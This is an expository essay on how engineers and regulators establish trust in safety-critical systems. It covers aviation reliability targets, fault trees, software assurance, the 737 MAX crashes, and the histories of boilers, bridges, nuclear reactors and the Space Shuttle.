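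Less severe conditions may occur more often, and the permitted rate rises a hundredfold at each step:

| Failure condition | Typical effect | Highest acceptable rate per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Crew too overloaded to rely on, or a few people seriously hurt or killed | About 1 in 10 million |
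| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

### A fault tree with two channels

To show that a design meets its limit, engineers often draw a fault tree. They put the failure condition at the top and work down to the individual failures that could cause it. If several failures must happen together, they join them with an AND gate and multiply their probabilities. If any one failure is enough, they use an OR gate and, for rare events, add the probabilities.

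Suppose that two computers each show the pilots whether the wings are level, and that losing both in cloud would be catastrophic. Each computer fails on average once in 100,000 hours, a self-test confirms before every flight that both are working, and a flight lasts five hours. Each computer then has a 5 × 10⁻⁵ chance of failing during a flight. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is the square of this, or 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ per flight. Dividing by five hours gives 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, which is half the permitted rate. The pair would therefore meet the target even though neither computer is remarkably reliable, and nobody would have to test anything for a billion hours.

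Now suppose that the self-test covers only the main computer, and that mechanics check the backup every 1,000 hours. A dead backup will go unnoticed for 500 hours on average, so there is a 0.5 per cent chance that it is dead when the main computer fails. The pair now fails about 5 × 10⁻⁸ times per hour, which is 50 times the limit, even though each computer is as reliable as before. To meet the limit, mechanics would have to check the backup about every 20 hours.

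Specialists still argue about how to average over such hidden failures. *Changes in Appendix F of AC 25.1309-1B*, an unsigned critique on MathPages, contends that the FAA garbled its formula in 2024 and that nobody can carry out the calculation as printed.

The assumption of independence matters even more. If both computers draw power from one supply that fails once in 10 million hours, the supply enters the tree through an OR gate and the total is about 100 times the limit. This is a common-cause failure, in which one cause makes several supposedly independent parts fail together. The FAA lists many other causes, including leaking fluid, a small fire, a sensor that feeds several systems, and a maintenance mistake that a mechanic repeats on both sides of the aircraft. Engineers look for them by checking, zone by zone, which parts a leak or a burst tyre could destroy together.

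### No single failure may be catastrophic

A manufacturer might respond by finding a power supply that fails only once in 10 billion hours. The total would then be 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, which is within the limit. The FAA would still reject the design, because designers must assume that any single part will fail during any flight, however reliable it is, and no such failure may be catastrophic. If a manufacturer cannot show that several failures are independent, they count as a single failure.

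British regulators at first set no numerical limit for an individual catastrophic condition because they expected designers to prevent any single failure from causing one. Even now, designers may ignore a single failure only if any experienced person would agree that it simply would not happen. They may not use a probability to argue this, and a clean service record, in the JAA's words, "may be extensive, but it can never be enough".

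The fail-safe rule protects passengers even when engineers' estimates of failure rates are badly wrong. If each computer in the example fails ten times as often as expected, both will fail together 100 times as often, but it will still take two failures to endanger the aircraft.

The target and the rule cover less than people might expect. Separate regulations cover the strength of the wings and fuselage, and engines that throw out broken parts. The calculation also leaves out the probability of pilot error, because the FAA does not think anyone can estimate it. If pilots would recognise a warning and could respond without excessive work, an analyst may assume they will respond correctly, which amounts to setting their chance of error at zero.

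### Software gets a level instead of a probability

Software does not wear out, so it has no failure rate like a pump's. It fails when it receives inputs that expose a mistake, and every copy contains the same mistakes. The JAA judged that nobody could determine how many errors remain in a program after development and testing, and excluded software from the numerical method. The FAA takes a similar approach, relying on a form of process assurance it calls development assurance.

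The usual standard for airborne software is DO-178C, published in 2011 by the American standards body RTCA. Each piece of software receives a design assurance level from A to E, based on the worst failure condition it could contribute to. Level A, for software that could contribute to a catastrophe, has 71 objectives, and for 30 of them someone other than the author must do the checking. Level D has 26 objectives and level E has none.

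At level A, developers write detailed requirements and trace each one to the code and the tests that check it. They also trace the code back to the requirements, so that nothing remains in the program without a reason. They test with abnormal inputs as well as normal ones. If the compiler, which turns source code into machine instructions, adds instructions that match nothing in the source, they verify those too.

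Level A also demands an unusually thorough measure of test coverage, called modified condition/decision coverage. Tests must show that every condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Take a simplified rule for the spoilers, the panels on the wings that rise after landing to press the aircraft onto its wheels. They open if both main landing-gear legs are compressed, or if the wheels are spinning fast. Four tests are enough:

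| Left leg compressed | Right leg compressed | Wheels spinning | Spoilers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | Open |
| No | Yes | No | Stay shut |
| Yes | No | No | Stay shut |
| Yes | No | Yes | Open |

The first two tests differ only in the left leg, so together they show that the left leg matters. Other pairs do the same for the right leg and the wheels. A decision with ten conditions can need as few as 11 tests, while testing every combination takes 1,024.

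In September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 with much the same logic landed at Warsaw on a wet runway. The right leg touched down first, the wheels skimmed the water without spinning up, and the left leg did not compress for about nine seconds. The spoilers therefore stayed shut, as in the second test. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway and two people died. Even perfect coverage would not have revealed the problem, because these tests compare the program with its requirements, and the requirements were wrong for that landing. Checking the requirements is a separate task, which the FAA expects engineers to do for the whole system.

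Nobody knows how to convert the 71 objectives into a failure rate. A claim of one in a billion for a function that includes software therefore combines a calculation about hardware with a judgement that the software was carefully made. Code coverage would be even less informative for a neural network, whose program repeats a few arithmetic steps for every input. A handful of tests could exercise all of that code and reveal very little about the millions of fitted numbers that determine the network's behaviour.

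### The record that needs explaining

In 2025 airlines had 51 accidents in 38.7 million flights, according to IATA (2026), their international trade association. Eight were fatal, killing 394 people on board. More than three-quarters of them died in two accidents, the crash of an Air India Boeing 787 and the collision of a regional jet with an army helicopter near Washington.

Fatal accidents are so rare that annual figures vary greatly. IATA's fatality risk, which counts a crash that kills half the people on board as half an accident, rose from 0.06 per million flights in 2024 to 0.17 in 2025. Five-year averages are steadier, and they improved from one fatal accident per 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 to one per 5.6 million in 2021–2025.

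If flights average two and a half hours, this record amounts to roughly one fatal accident per 14 million flight hours. If faulty systems still cause a tenth of these accidents, they cause one per 140 million hours, about 14 times better than the British goal of one per 10 million. Both assumptions are rough, and the one-tenth share is an estimate from the 1960s. But airliners would still comfortably meet the goal if the share were three times as large.

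The safety record also depends on much more than certified equipment. According to IATA, jets registered in Africa averaged 5.37 accidents per million flights over the past five years, about 38 times the 0.14 averaged by those registered in North Asia. The counts are small, at roughly three accidents a year for African jets and one for North Asian jets. Still, airlines in both regions fly largely the same Boeing and Airbus models, so most of the difference must come from factors such as maintenance, training, runways and the age of the aircraft. IATA says rigid obstacles near runways probably caused deaths in several accidents that people might otherwise have survived.

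### Downer's argument

John Downer, who studies science and technology at the University of Bristol, thinks that tests and calculations cannot explain the reliability of the aircraft themselves. He has described an "aviation paradox" in which nobody should, in principle, be able to establish such extreme reliability in advance, yet manufacturers predict it and airliners achieve it.

In *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, Downer explains that to design a machine that fails once in 10,000 hours, engineers must understand everything likely to happen to it in that time. To reach 100,000 hours, they must also anticipate events ten times as rare, such as a metal corroding in an unusual climate or an odd combination of inputs making a program fail. Their tests and models always simplify the world, and each tenfold increase in reliability makes it more likely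 that something they left out will matter. Downer calls the resulting crashes "rational accidents", because engineers can do everything properly and still hold a false belief about how their machine works.

He concludes that the industry reached a billion hours by learning from its failures. Engineers calculated what they could, flew the aircraft, investigated crashes and near misses, and corrected what they had misunderstood. They also kept to one basic design for decades and often delayed or rejected new materials and layouts, even when these promised a commercial advantage.

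This argument depends on designs changing little from one model to the next. If flights average two and a half hours, the world's airlines fly roughly 97 million hours a year, so they take about ten years to accumulate a billion. A new model may have flown only a few thousand hours in testing when it enters service, and the industry's experience is evidence about that model only if it closely resembles its predecessors.

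Downer doubts that regulators can enforce these habits, because they can demand more scrutiny for a new design than for a light modification but cannot define exactly what a light modification is. Governments also do not always carry out the investigations that learning depends on. IATA found that they had completed only 63 per cent of the required reports on accidents between 2019 and 2023, and 19 per cent in Africa.

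In January 2024 a panel covering an unused door blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. Investigators later confirmed that Boeing workers had not refitted its four retaining bolts. Downer found such an ordinary mistake more worrying than a mysterious one would have been. He suggests that a company that forgets bolts is unlikely to be making the expensive, hard-to-justify choices that extreme reliability depends on, although he warns against drawing large conclusions from small samples.

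### The case for certification

Downer's march of nines is less of a problem for a fail-safe design than for a single part. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, point out that a shipbuilder can provide lifeboats without predicting every way the ship might sink. Similarly, a designer who makes an airliner able to fly on one engine does not need to know every reason the other might stop. With two independent channels, engineers need to know how each behaves over 100,000 hours, and can then multiply their failure probabilities to get the much smaller probability that both fail.

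Downer could reply that independence is a belief about the world, and that a one-in-a-billion common cause is as hard to anticipate as any other rare event. This is a strong reply, and it means the numerical claim is only as reliable as the search for common causes. But engineers do find some of them. When an engineer notices on a drawing that two hydraulic lines run past the same tyre and moves one, no accident follows and nobody records the success. A history based on accidents will therefore understate how much certification contributes to safety.

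The safety record of new designs is a better test of Downer's view. The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, supports him. In its makers' tests, a section of cabin withstood about 16,000 cycles of pressure before it cracked, but in January 1954 a Comet broke up in the air after fewer than 1,300 pressurised flights. Engineers had previously subjected the test section to a much higher pressure, which strengthened the metal around its windows. This made the section stronger than the cabins in service, so even a careful test overestimated how long they would last.

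Later innovations have had much better safety records. Boeing's first airliner with electronic flight controls, the 777, entered service in 1995, and no passenger died in a crash of one until 2013. Carbon-fibre composites make up about half the structure of the Boeing 787 by weight, and airlines have flown it since 2011 without a fatal structural failure. In their preliminary report on the Air India 787 crash, investigators found that both engines had lost power after their fuel switches moved to the cut-off position, and they did not blame the airframe. When a mostly composite Airbus A350 hit a coastguard aircraft in Tokyo in 2024, all 379 people on the Airbus escaped before fire destroyed it.

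Boeing had calculated that a battery on its 787 would give off smoke less than once in 10 million flight hours. In January 2013 two did so within nine days, when the fleet had flown fewer than 100,000 hours. If Boeing's figure had been right, the chance of two or more such events in that time would have been about one in 20,000. Regulators grounded the fleet, and Boeing enclosed the battery in a steel box that vents smoke outside the aircraft, so that a fire would do little damage if one did occur. Downer was right to distrust this kind of calculation, but nobody died, and the fix was a familiar fail-safe design that did not require a better estimate.

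Engineers had used composites for decades in smaller parts and in military aircraft, so Downer might say that they were not really new. That would fit his picture of gradual change, but it also makes his theory hard to test, since almost any successful innovation looks gradual in retrospect. His argument is more convincing as a claim about what manufacturers can know before an aircraft enters service than as a claim that safety requires them to leave the design alone.

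### The 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX was an update of a long-established design that first flew in 1967, but Boeing gave it larger engines, mounted further forward, which tended to push the nose up when it was already high. To make the aircraft handle like the earlier 737s that pilots knew, Boeing added software called MCAS, which moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down and could take the aircraft out of the pilots' control.

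Boeing at first intended MCAS for rare high-speed manoeuvres. It later extended the software to low speeds and let it move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees in one activation, instead of 0.6. MCAS took its reading of the nose's angle to the oncoming air from one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two.

Boeing's safety assessment assumed that if MCAS activated by mistake, pilots would recognise the problem within seconds and respond as they would to any other runaway movement of the tail. On that assumption, Boeing classed the failure condition as major in normal flight. The rule against single failures applies only to catastrophic conditions, and the probability limit for a major condition is 10,000 times looser than for a catastrophic one, so relying on one sensor was acceptable. In simulator tests, Boeing moved the tail as MCAS would, but did not reproduce the other alarms that a broken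 sensor would set off. Congressional investigators later reported that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond and had called the result catastrophic.

In October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. The control column shook to warn of a stall, the instruments showed conflicting speeds and altitudes, and each time the pilots raised the nose, MCAS pushed it down. All 189 people on board died. The FAA then estimated that, without a fix, the MAX might have about 15 fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. It reminded pilots of the emergency procedure and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. In March 2019 another MAX crashed in Ethiopia in much the same way, killing 157 people.

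The main problem with the safety assessment was an assumption about people, not the arithmetic. The classification of MCAS depended on that assumption, and later steps, including the failure rate and the number of sensors, followed from it. Downer counts the crashes as avoidable, unlike his rational accidents, because tests could have found the flaw. A realistic simulator session might well have exposed it. The FAA grounded the MAX after the second crash and lifted the order in November 2020, and US airlines resumed passenger flights with the MAX at the end of December. MCAS now compares both sensors and activates only once each time they indicate that the nose is too high.

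In 2020 Congress told the FAA to emphasise how manufacturers document failures and pilots' response times. The FAA now asks manufacturers to verify that a warning will appear, that pilots will recognise it and that they can reasonably be expected to act in time. Manufacturers should consult pilots and human-factors specialists, and change the system if the crew might not cope. But if they judge the warning clear and the workload acceptable, they may still assume the pilots will respond correctly.

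### Accidents in which every part works

Safety engineer Nancy Leveson has long argued that accidents can happen when no component has failed. In 2011, Dulac and colleagues described working components that interact unsafely. The Warsaw landing fits this description closely, because the legs, the wheels and the software all did what their designers intended. In the MAX crashes a sensor went wrong, but MCAS followed its specification, and a more reliable computer would have pushed the nose down just as hard.

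A fault tree is poorly suited to finding such accidents, because engineers build it out of failures. Leveson instead treats safety as a problem of control. In her method, STPA, analysts identify which commands would be dangerous in which circumstances, then work out how the system could still give them. For MCAS, an analyst might write down "pushes the nose down when the aircraft is not close to a stall" and look for every way this could happen, including a faulty sensor, a confused crew and a mistaken requirement. The method produces no failure rate, so a regulator cannot compare its result with the one-in-a-billion target, and it still depends on somebody thinking of the dangerous command.

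Dulac and colleagues also warn against relying too much on redundancy. They are responding to the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant that accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in ways nobody can foresee and where trouble spreads too quickly for operators to stop it. Perrow observed that safety devices add complexity and can cause accidents themselves. In 1966, for instance, engineers had installed a piece of zirconium in the Fermi reactor in Michigan as an extra precaution, but it broke loose and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. Dulac and colleagues accept the example but think Perrow's conclusion is too pessimistic, because he considers no remedy except redundancy. Designers can also remove a hazard altogether, simplify the system or loosen the connections between its parts.

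Air traffic control is their example of loose connections. Controllers divide the sky into sectors, limit how aircraft pass from one to the next, and keep aircraft far enough apart that they have time to correct a mistake. An error by a controller or a pilot usually reduces that spacing instead of causing a collision. This protection works whatever caused the error, even if no manufacturer has included that cause in a fault tree.

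## How did boilers, bridges, reactors and spacecraft come to be trusted?

Airlines carried passengers for decades before regulators set a numerical safety target for aircraft systems. The builders of steam boilers, bridges, reactors and spacecraft also put people at risk before they knew how large the risk was, but they learned about it in different ways. Boilers became safe without anyone calculating a probability of failure, while NASA lost two Space Shuttle crews despite having several such figures.

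### Steam boilers

James Watt ran his steam engines at 5 to 15 pounds per square inch and opposed much higher pressures because he expected boilers to explode. Soon after his patent expired in 1800, Oliver Evans in the United States and Richard Trevithick in England built high-pressure engines that were more powerful and cheaper to run. Steamboat owners adopted them widely, and boilers exploded as Watt had expected. Nancy Leveson, the safety engineer who developed STPA, cites an official American estimate that 233 steamboat explosions between 1816 and 1848 killed 2,562 people and injured 2,097. Her account is in "High-Pressure Steam Engines and Computer Software", a paper from the early 1990s that IEEE PSES's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter* reprinted in 2021.

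Engines improved faster than boilers. Engineers soon understood how steam drives a piston, but they knew little about how pressure builds up in a boiler or how corrosion weakens it. They added safety valves, which let out steam at a set pressure, and lead plugs meant to melt if the boiler overheated, but explosions still became more frequent. According to Leveson, the designers had misjudged the operators as well as the physics. They assumed careful, competent people would run the engines, but many operators had little training and could get more work done by overriding the safety devices.

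Governments were reluctant to interfere. In 1817 a British parliamentary committee recommended frequent boiler inspections, but nobody put this into effect. In the United States, Senator Thomas Hart Benton helped to defeat a bill on steamboat boilers. He remarked that he always asked whether the machinery was in good order and had never met with an accident, but this was only one passenger's experience. Lawmakers in both countries made owners compensate the families of passengers who died through neglect. They expected the owners' self-interest to prevent explosions, but the number of explosions did not fall.

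Meanwhile the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia spent six years studying boiler explosions, with help from the US government's first grant for technological research. Its investigators disproved several popular theories and wrote guidelines for building safer boilers. In 1852 Congress passed a law that sent inspectors onto steamboats. The inspectors tested boilers by pumping in cold water at more than the working pressure. Water hardly compresses, so a weak boiler would leak or split during the test instead of exploding. Steamboat accidents became less common, even though engineers did not understand how boilers generate steam until well after 1850.

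Inspection did not prevent every disaster. In April 1865 the steamboat *Sultana*, crammed with Union soldiers returning from prison camps, exploded on the Mississippi, killing more than 1,100 people. A mechanic had recently put a thin patch on a leaking boiler.

The 1852 law also left out factories and locomotives. Insurers filled part of the gap. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, which opened in 1866, insured the boilers it inspected, so it had its own money at stake. Britain adopted strict standards earlier and applied them more widely. Leveson reports that boiler explosions killed 14 people in Britain in 1905, compared with 383 in the United States. These figures aren't adjusted for the number of boilers, but the United States had only about twice Britain's population, so a larger number of boilers probably doesn't explain a 27-fold difference.

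A boiler explosion in 1905 destroyed a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and killed 58 people. Massachusetts then wrote rules for boilers, and other states wrote different ones. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) produced a uniform code, dated 1914.

The ASME code relied on a safety factor, which is the load that would break a structure divided by the load it has to carry. A cylindrical boiler bursts when the pressure times the radius, divided by the wall thickness, exceeds the strength of the metal. Suppose a boiler has a radius of 750 millimetres and a 12-millimetre wall of steel that breaks at 380 newtons per square millimetre. If its seams are as strong as its plates, it will burst at about 60 atmospheres. ASME required a safety factor of five, which limits this boiler to 12 atmospheres. If rust eats away a quarter of the wall, the boiler can still withstand 45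 atmospheres, nearly four times its working pressure.

Engineers in 1914 chose a safety factor of five for boilers based on experience. The factor is not a measure of how often boilers will explode, which the engineers had no way to calculate. As steel, welding and inspection improved, ASME lowered the factor to four and then, in 1999, to 3.5.

### Bridges

Bridge builders also used safety factors, but a safety factor only protects people if engineers have correctly estimated both the load and the strength. Engineers got both wrong on the Quebec Bridge, a railway bridge across the St Lawrence planned to have the longest span in the world. Its designers lengthened the span from 1,600 to 1,800 feet but kept their old estimate of the steel's weight, and the real structure was nearly a fifth heavier. When the error was discovered, Theodore Cooper, the consulting engineer, judged that the bridge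 could tolerate the extra stress.

In August 1907 workers noticed that some of the steel members near the piers were bending. On 29 August Cooper telegraphed the contractor from New York to add no more load, but nobody passed the order on to the site in time. The southern half of the bridge collapsed that afternoon, killing 75 of the 86 people on it.

The Quebec Bridge weighed more than its designers had estimated, but the extra weight alone would not have brought it down in 1907. Each member that buckled consisted of several steel ribs joined by a lattice of light bars, and the lattice was too weak to make the ribs act as one column. A hypothetical member with a safety factor of two on paper would still be safe under a load 20 per cent above the estimate, because the factor would be 1.67. If a weak lattice also halved the member's strength, the factor would drop to 0.83 and the member would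 fail. A royal commission concluded that engineers did not yet know enough about large steel columns to design such a bridge economically. The builders of the replacement used far more steel. Even so, 13 workers died in 1916 when the central span fell as it was being lifted into place. Trains began crossing the following year.

The designers of the Tacoma Narrows suspension bridge in Washington State did not account for the force that destroyed it. The bridge opened in July 1940 with a main span of 2,800 feet and a deck stiffened by girders only 8 feet deep. It was strong enough for the steady push of a severe storm, but on 7 November it broke apart in a wind of about 42 mph. When the deck twisted, it changed the flow of air around it, and the changed flow twisted it further, so each swing drew more energy from the wind than the structure could absorb. The engineers who investigated reported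 that the bridge could safely resist all the steady forces that designers usually considered.

No person died at Tacoma Narrows, but the collapse is a warning against relying on theory or insurance alone. Wind had wrecked several suspension bridges in the nineteenth century, including one at Wheeling in 1854, but designers had come to see this as a problem of older, lighter bridges. The insurers also missed the danger. One agent had pocketed the premium on an $800,000 policy, apparently because he expected no claim. Engineers now test models of long bridges in wind tunnels, and the replacement at Tacoma, which opened in 1950, has deep, open trusses that let the wind through.

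Since the 1970s, the writers of structural codes have tried to connect safety factors with probability. They use a reliability index, which compares the average gap between strength and load with how much the two vary. Suppose that a steel member can carry 2,000 kilonewtons on average, and that the heaviest load in its lifetime will average 1,000 kilonewtons. If each has a standard deviation (a measure of typical variation) of 200 kilonewtons, the index β is:

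β = (2,000 − 1,000) / √(200² + 200²) ≈ 3.5

If both quantities follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, the load has about a 1 in 5,000 chance of exceeding the strength. If the standard deviations are instead 300, β falls to 2.4 and the chance of failure rises to about 1 in 110. The average strength is still twice the average load, so the safety factor is the same for both members and doesn't reflect the difference in risk.

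The chance of failure also depends on the shape of the distributions. If the strength and load in the first example follow lognormal distributions, which have a longer tail of high values, it is about 1 in 1,400 instead of 1 in 5,000. Engineers rarely have enough data on extreme loads to know which shape is right.

Code writers therefore treat these probabilities as notional. When Andrzej Nowak and his colleagues calibrated the American highway bridge code in the 1990s, they calculated β for many existing designs. They set a target of 3.5 over 75 years, in line with the designs that engineers already considered satisfactory, and chose load and strength factors that would bring new bridges close to it. A β of 3.5 corresponds to a calculated failure probability of about 1 in 4,300. The European code has a target of 3.8 over 50 years, or about 1 in 14,000, but it cautions that β does not necessarily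 indicate how often structures fail, because real failures depend heavily on human error, which the calculation leaves out. Engineers can still use β to make short and long bridges, or steel and concrete ones, about equally safe.

### Reactors

Nuclear engineers could not spend a century learning from accidents. In 1957, the year the first large American nuclear power station started up, a government study estimated that the worst accident might kill 3,400 people. Private insurers would cover only $60 million of damage per accident, so Congress added $500 million of public money and capped the industry's liability. Insurers, who had helped to make boilers safe, carried only a small part of the nuclear risk.

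Designers relied on defence in depth, or several layers of protection in case any one fails. In a typical reactor, ceramic pellets hold most of the radioactive material, sealed metal tubes hold the pellets, a thick steel vessel holds the tubes, and a containment building surrounds the vessel. Emergency pumps cool the fuel if the normal water supply fails, and diesel generators power the pumps if the grid fails. If these layers fail, the authorities can evacuate the surrounding area. Engineers can design a plant this way without estimating the probability of an accident, but it is then hard to know whether the layers are sufficient.

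Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led the first thorough attempt to estimate the risk of reactor accidents. His team published the Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400) for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in 1975. They used event trees, which start with something going wrong and branch each time a safety system either works or fails. Suppose a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years of a reactor's operation. If emergency cooling fails in 1 of every 100 such breaks, this sequence melts the core once in 100,000 years. If the containment then fails one time in ten, a large amount of radioactive material escapes once in a million years. Analysts use fault trees to estimate each branch's probability, then add up the frequencies of all sequences that end in the same kind of damage. This method is called probabilistic risk assessment.

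As in aviation, common-cause failures can account for most of the estimated risk. Boyer (2017), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)*, a set of NASA training slides, gives the example of two valves that each fail one time in 1,000. If their failures are independent, both fail one time in a million. But if 4.7 per cent of failures have a cause that affects both valves, a value that NASA takes from nuclear industry data, both fail 48 times in a million. With a third valve, the estimate falls to one in a billion if failures are independent, but only to 47 in a million if some share a cause. Boyer notes that a more detailed model would lower the 47 to 26, which is still 26,000 times the estimate for three independent valves.

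Rasmussen's team examined two American reactors in detail and estimated that a core would melt once in 20,000 reactor-years. They calculated that 100 such plants would give an average American a 1 in 5 billion chance each year of dying in a reactor accident, compared with 1 in 4,000 for a car crash. The study's summary compared the danger from reactors with that from meteorites.

In 1978 a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis praised the study's method but was sure that the study had greatly understated the uncertainty in its results. The group could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low. It also said that the summary described the report poorly, and in January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary. Two months later, about half the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania melted, although the containment held and very little radiation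 reached the public.

The accident record since then looks worse than the estimate, but how much worse depends on what counts as an accident. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014), in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, count three worldwide: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. Other ways of counting, with roughly the same operating experience, give very different rates:

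| What counts | Core melts | Reactor-years, roughly | One per |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents worldwide | 3 | 15,000 | 5,000 |
| Melted reactors worldwide, with three at Fukushima | 5 | 15,000 | 3,000 |
| The same, plus four smaller accidents in 1966–1980 | 9 | 15,000 | 1,700 |
| Accidents worldwide up to Chernobyl | 2 | 4,000 | 2,000 |
| Only accidents of a kind the study covered | 1 | 15,000 | 15,000 |
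| Accidents in the United States since its first large plants | 1 | 4,000 | 4,000 |

If the estimate of one in 20,000 were right for every reactor in the world, the chance of three or more accidents in 15,000 reactor-years would be about 4 per cent, so the worldwide record is fairly strong evidence against it as a global figure. For the United States alone, the chance of at least one accident in 4,000 reactor-years would be 18 per cent, so the American record hardly counts against the estimate.

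Defenders of the study can exclude Chernobyl because the study covered two American plants, whereas the Soviet reactor had a design that became unstable at low power and lacked a Western-style containment building. Benjamin and colleagues also exclude Three Mile Island, because poor control-room instruments misled its operators, a problem Rasmussen's team had not modelled. That leaves only Fukushima, and one accident in 15,000 reactor-years is close to the prediction.

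This assesses the calculation fairly but the guarantee poorly, because people who live near a reactor want to know how often reactors melt for any reason, including reasons analysts did not consider. Chernobyl's design is a good reason to exclude it from a judgement on American plants, but Three Mile Island was an American plant with the same general type of reactor as one of the two in the study. If analysts discard every accident they failed to foresee, no record could refute their predictions. Benjamin and colleagues seem to accept this, because they conclude that the total risk in the 1970s was 4 to 10 times the predicted risk.

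The disagreement over whether to count Fukushima as one accident or three is harder to settle. A tsunami flooded the backup generators of several reactors at once, and three cores melted. A statistician would count one event, because the three failures had the same cause. But a rate per reactor-year is supposed to cover every reactor, and someone who multiplied the risk of one reactor by the number on the site would have missed the possibility of losing three together. Since 2014, operators have added about 5,000 reactor-years without another meltdown, which lowers the rate to one accident in roughly 6,700 reactor-years.

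### Spacecraft

NASA calculated the risk of its Apollo missions in the 1960s. One assessment put the chance of success at "less than 5 percent", Harry Jones recalls in *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*. NASA's administrator thought such numbers could do irreparable harm and stopped the work. Apollo crews then landed on the Moon in six of seven attempts. If each attempt had had a 5 per cent chance of success, the probability of at least six successes would have been about one in ten million.

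The estimate was therefore badly wrong for the spacecraft that NASA eventually flew, although Jones believes fear of failure made the engineers so careful. Their success encouraged NASA to trust good engineering over statistics. In an audit that the National Academies Press published after the Challenger accident, a committee quoted NASA's definition of risk as a "qualitative" chance of loss.

The Space Shuttle first flew in 1981. On the program's 25th flight, in January 1986, hot gas escaped through a joint in one of the Shuttle Challenger's two solid-fuel boosters, and Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. The physicist Richard Feynman reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the presidential commission's report, that working engineers expected NASA to lose about one Shuttle in 100 flights. Managers expected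 it to lose one in 100,000, which would mean one loss in almost 300 years of daily launches.

NASA could have estimated the Shuttle's risk from the record of earlier solid-fuel rockets. Out of nearly 2,900 flights, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman allowed for early mistakes that engineers had since corrected, and suggested that 1 in 50 was more reasonable for a mature rocket. Exceptional care might achieve 1 in 100. Since every Shuttle had two boosters, even 1 in 100 implied about one loss in every 50 flights.

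Estimates for the Shuttle's liquid-fuel main engines varied just as widely. Engineers at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer, put the chance of failure at 1 in 10,000, NASA's engineers at the Marshall centre put it at 1 in 300, and their managers put it at 1 in 100,000. An independent consultant suggested 1 or 2 in 100. Feynman made his own estimate from the test record, in which the engines had run for 250,000 seconds and failed seriously about 16 times, 13 of them in the first half of that period. Engineers had fixed many of the faults, but he thought it reasonable to expect at least one new surprise in the next 250,000 seconds. An engine ran for about 500 seconds on each mission, so this comes to one surprise in 500 engine flights. Having three engines raised the risk per mission, but the Shuttle could survive some of these failures, so he would not put the risk below 1 in 500 per mission, even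 before counting the known problems.

Some of NASA's confidence came from misusing the safety factor. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints in the boosters, and on an earlier flight hot gas had eaten about a sixth of the way through one. In a test, a ring failed only when engineers cut it three times as deep, so officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman compared this with a new bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through under its normal load. That is not a safety factor of three, because the designer did not intend the beam to crack at all. The O-rings were not supposed to erode either, and NASA did not understand why the damage was worse on some flights than on others.

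Each joint had a second O-ring as a backup. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues point out in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that the rings were not independent, because the failure of the first led to the failure of the second. The backup may even have made the flight more dangerous, since it helped persuade officials that they could launch in cold weather.

Feynman had a much higher opinion of the Shuttle's software. Programmers checked it in small pieces before testing the whole, and a separate group then looked for mistakes as a suspicious customer would. Still, NASA later estimated a 1 in 600 chance that an error in the flight software would kill the crew on the first flight (cited in Orr, 2015).

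In February 2003 Columbia broke up on re-entry because a piece of insulating foam had struck its wing during launch. The Shuttle programme ended in 2011 with two losses in 135 flights, a rate of 1 in 68. If the risk per flight had been the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000, the chance of two or more losses would have been about one in a million, compared with 39 per cent at the engineers' figure of 1 in 100.

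Near the end of the shuttle programme, NASA estimated how dangerous the early flights had been. In *Shuttle Risk Progression*, Hamlin (2011) started with an up-to-date risk assessment, put back the faults that engineers had since removed, and calculated that the first flight had a 1 in 12 chance of killing its crew. *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy* (Pearlman, 2011) relayed a newspaper report on an earlier version of the results, which gave a 1 in 9 chance for each of the first nine flights, 1 in 10 for the next 16, and 1 in 90 by 2011.

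These figures are also calculations, and they use knowledge NASA gained from the accidents. They are somewhat higher than the early record suggests. At the risks given in the newspaper report, NASA should have expected to lose two or three Shuttles in its first 25 flights, but it lost one. The chance of losing no more than one was about one in four, so the figures are plausible, but the record cannot confirm them.

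Hamlin also found that experience alone did not make the Shuttle safer. The risk hardly changed over the first 25 flights, because engineers had not yet dealt with its main causes. It fell by about 40 per cent after they redesigned the boosters following the loss of Challenger. According to Benjamin and colleagues, it then rose by about 80 per cent in the late 1990s, when NASA stopped using Freon to apply foam to the fuel tank and more pieces of foam began to hit the spacecraft. NASA had made the change to comply with a government rule, and nobody realised how dangerous the change was.

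The Shuttle's programme manager was only partly right when he said there had been no way to know the real risk at the time. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that even a detailed risk assessment just before the Challenger accident would have understated the danger by a factor of five, so it might have given a risk of about 1 in 50 instead of 1 in 10. But 1 in 50 is 2,000 times the managers' figure, and one early analyst had already estimated 1 in 35.

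### Rankings and totals

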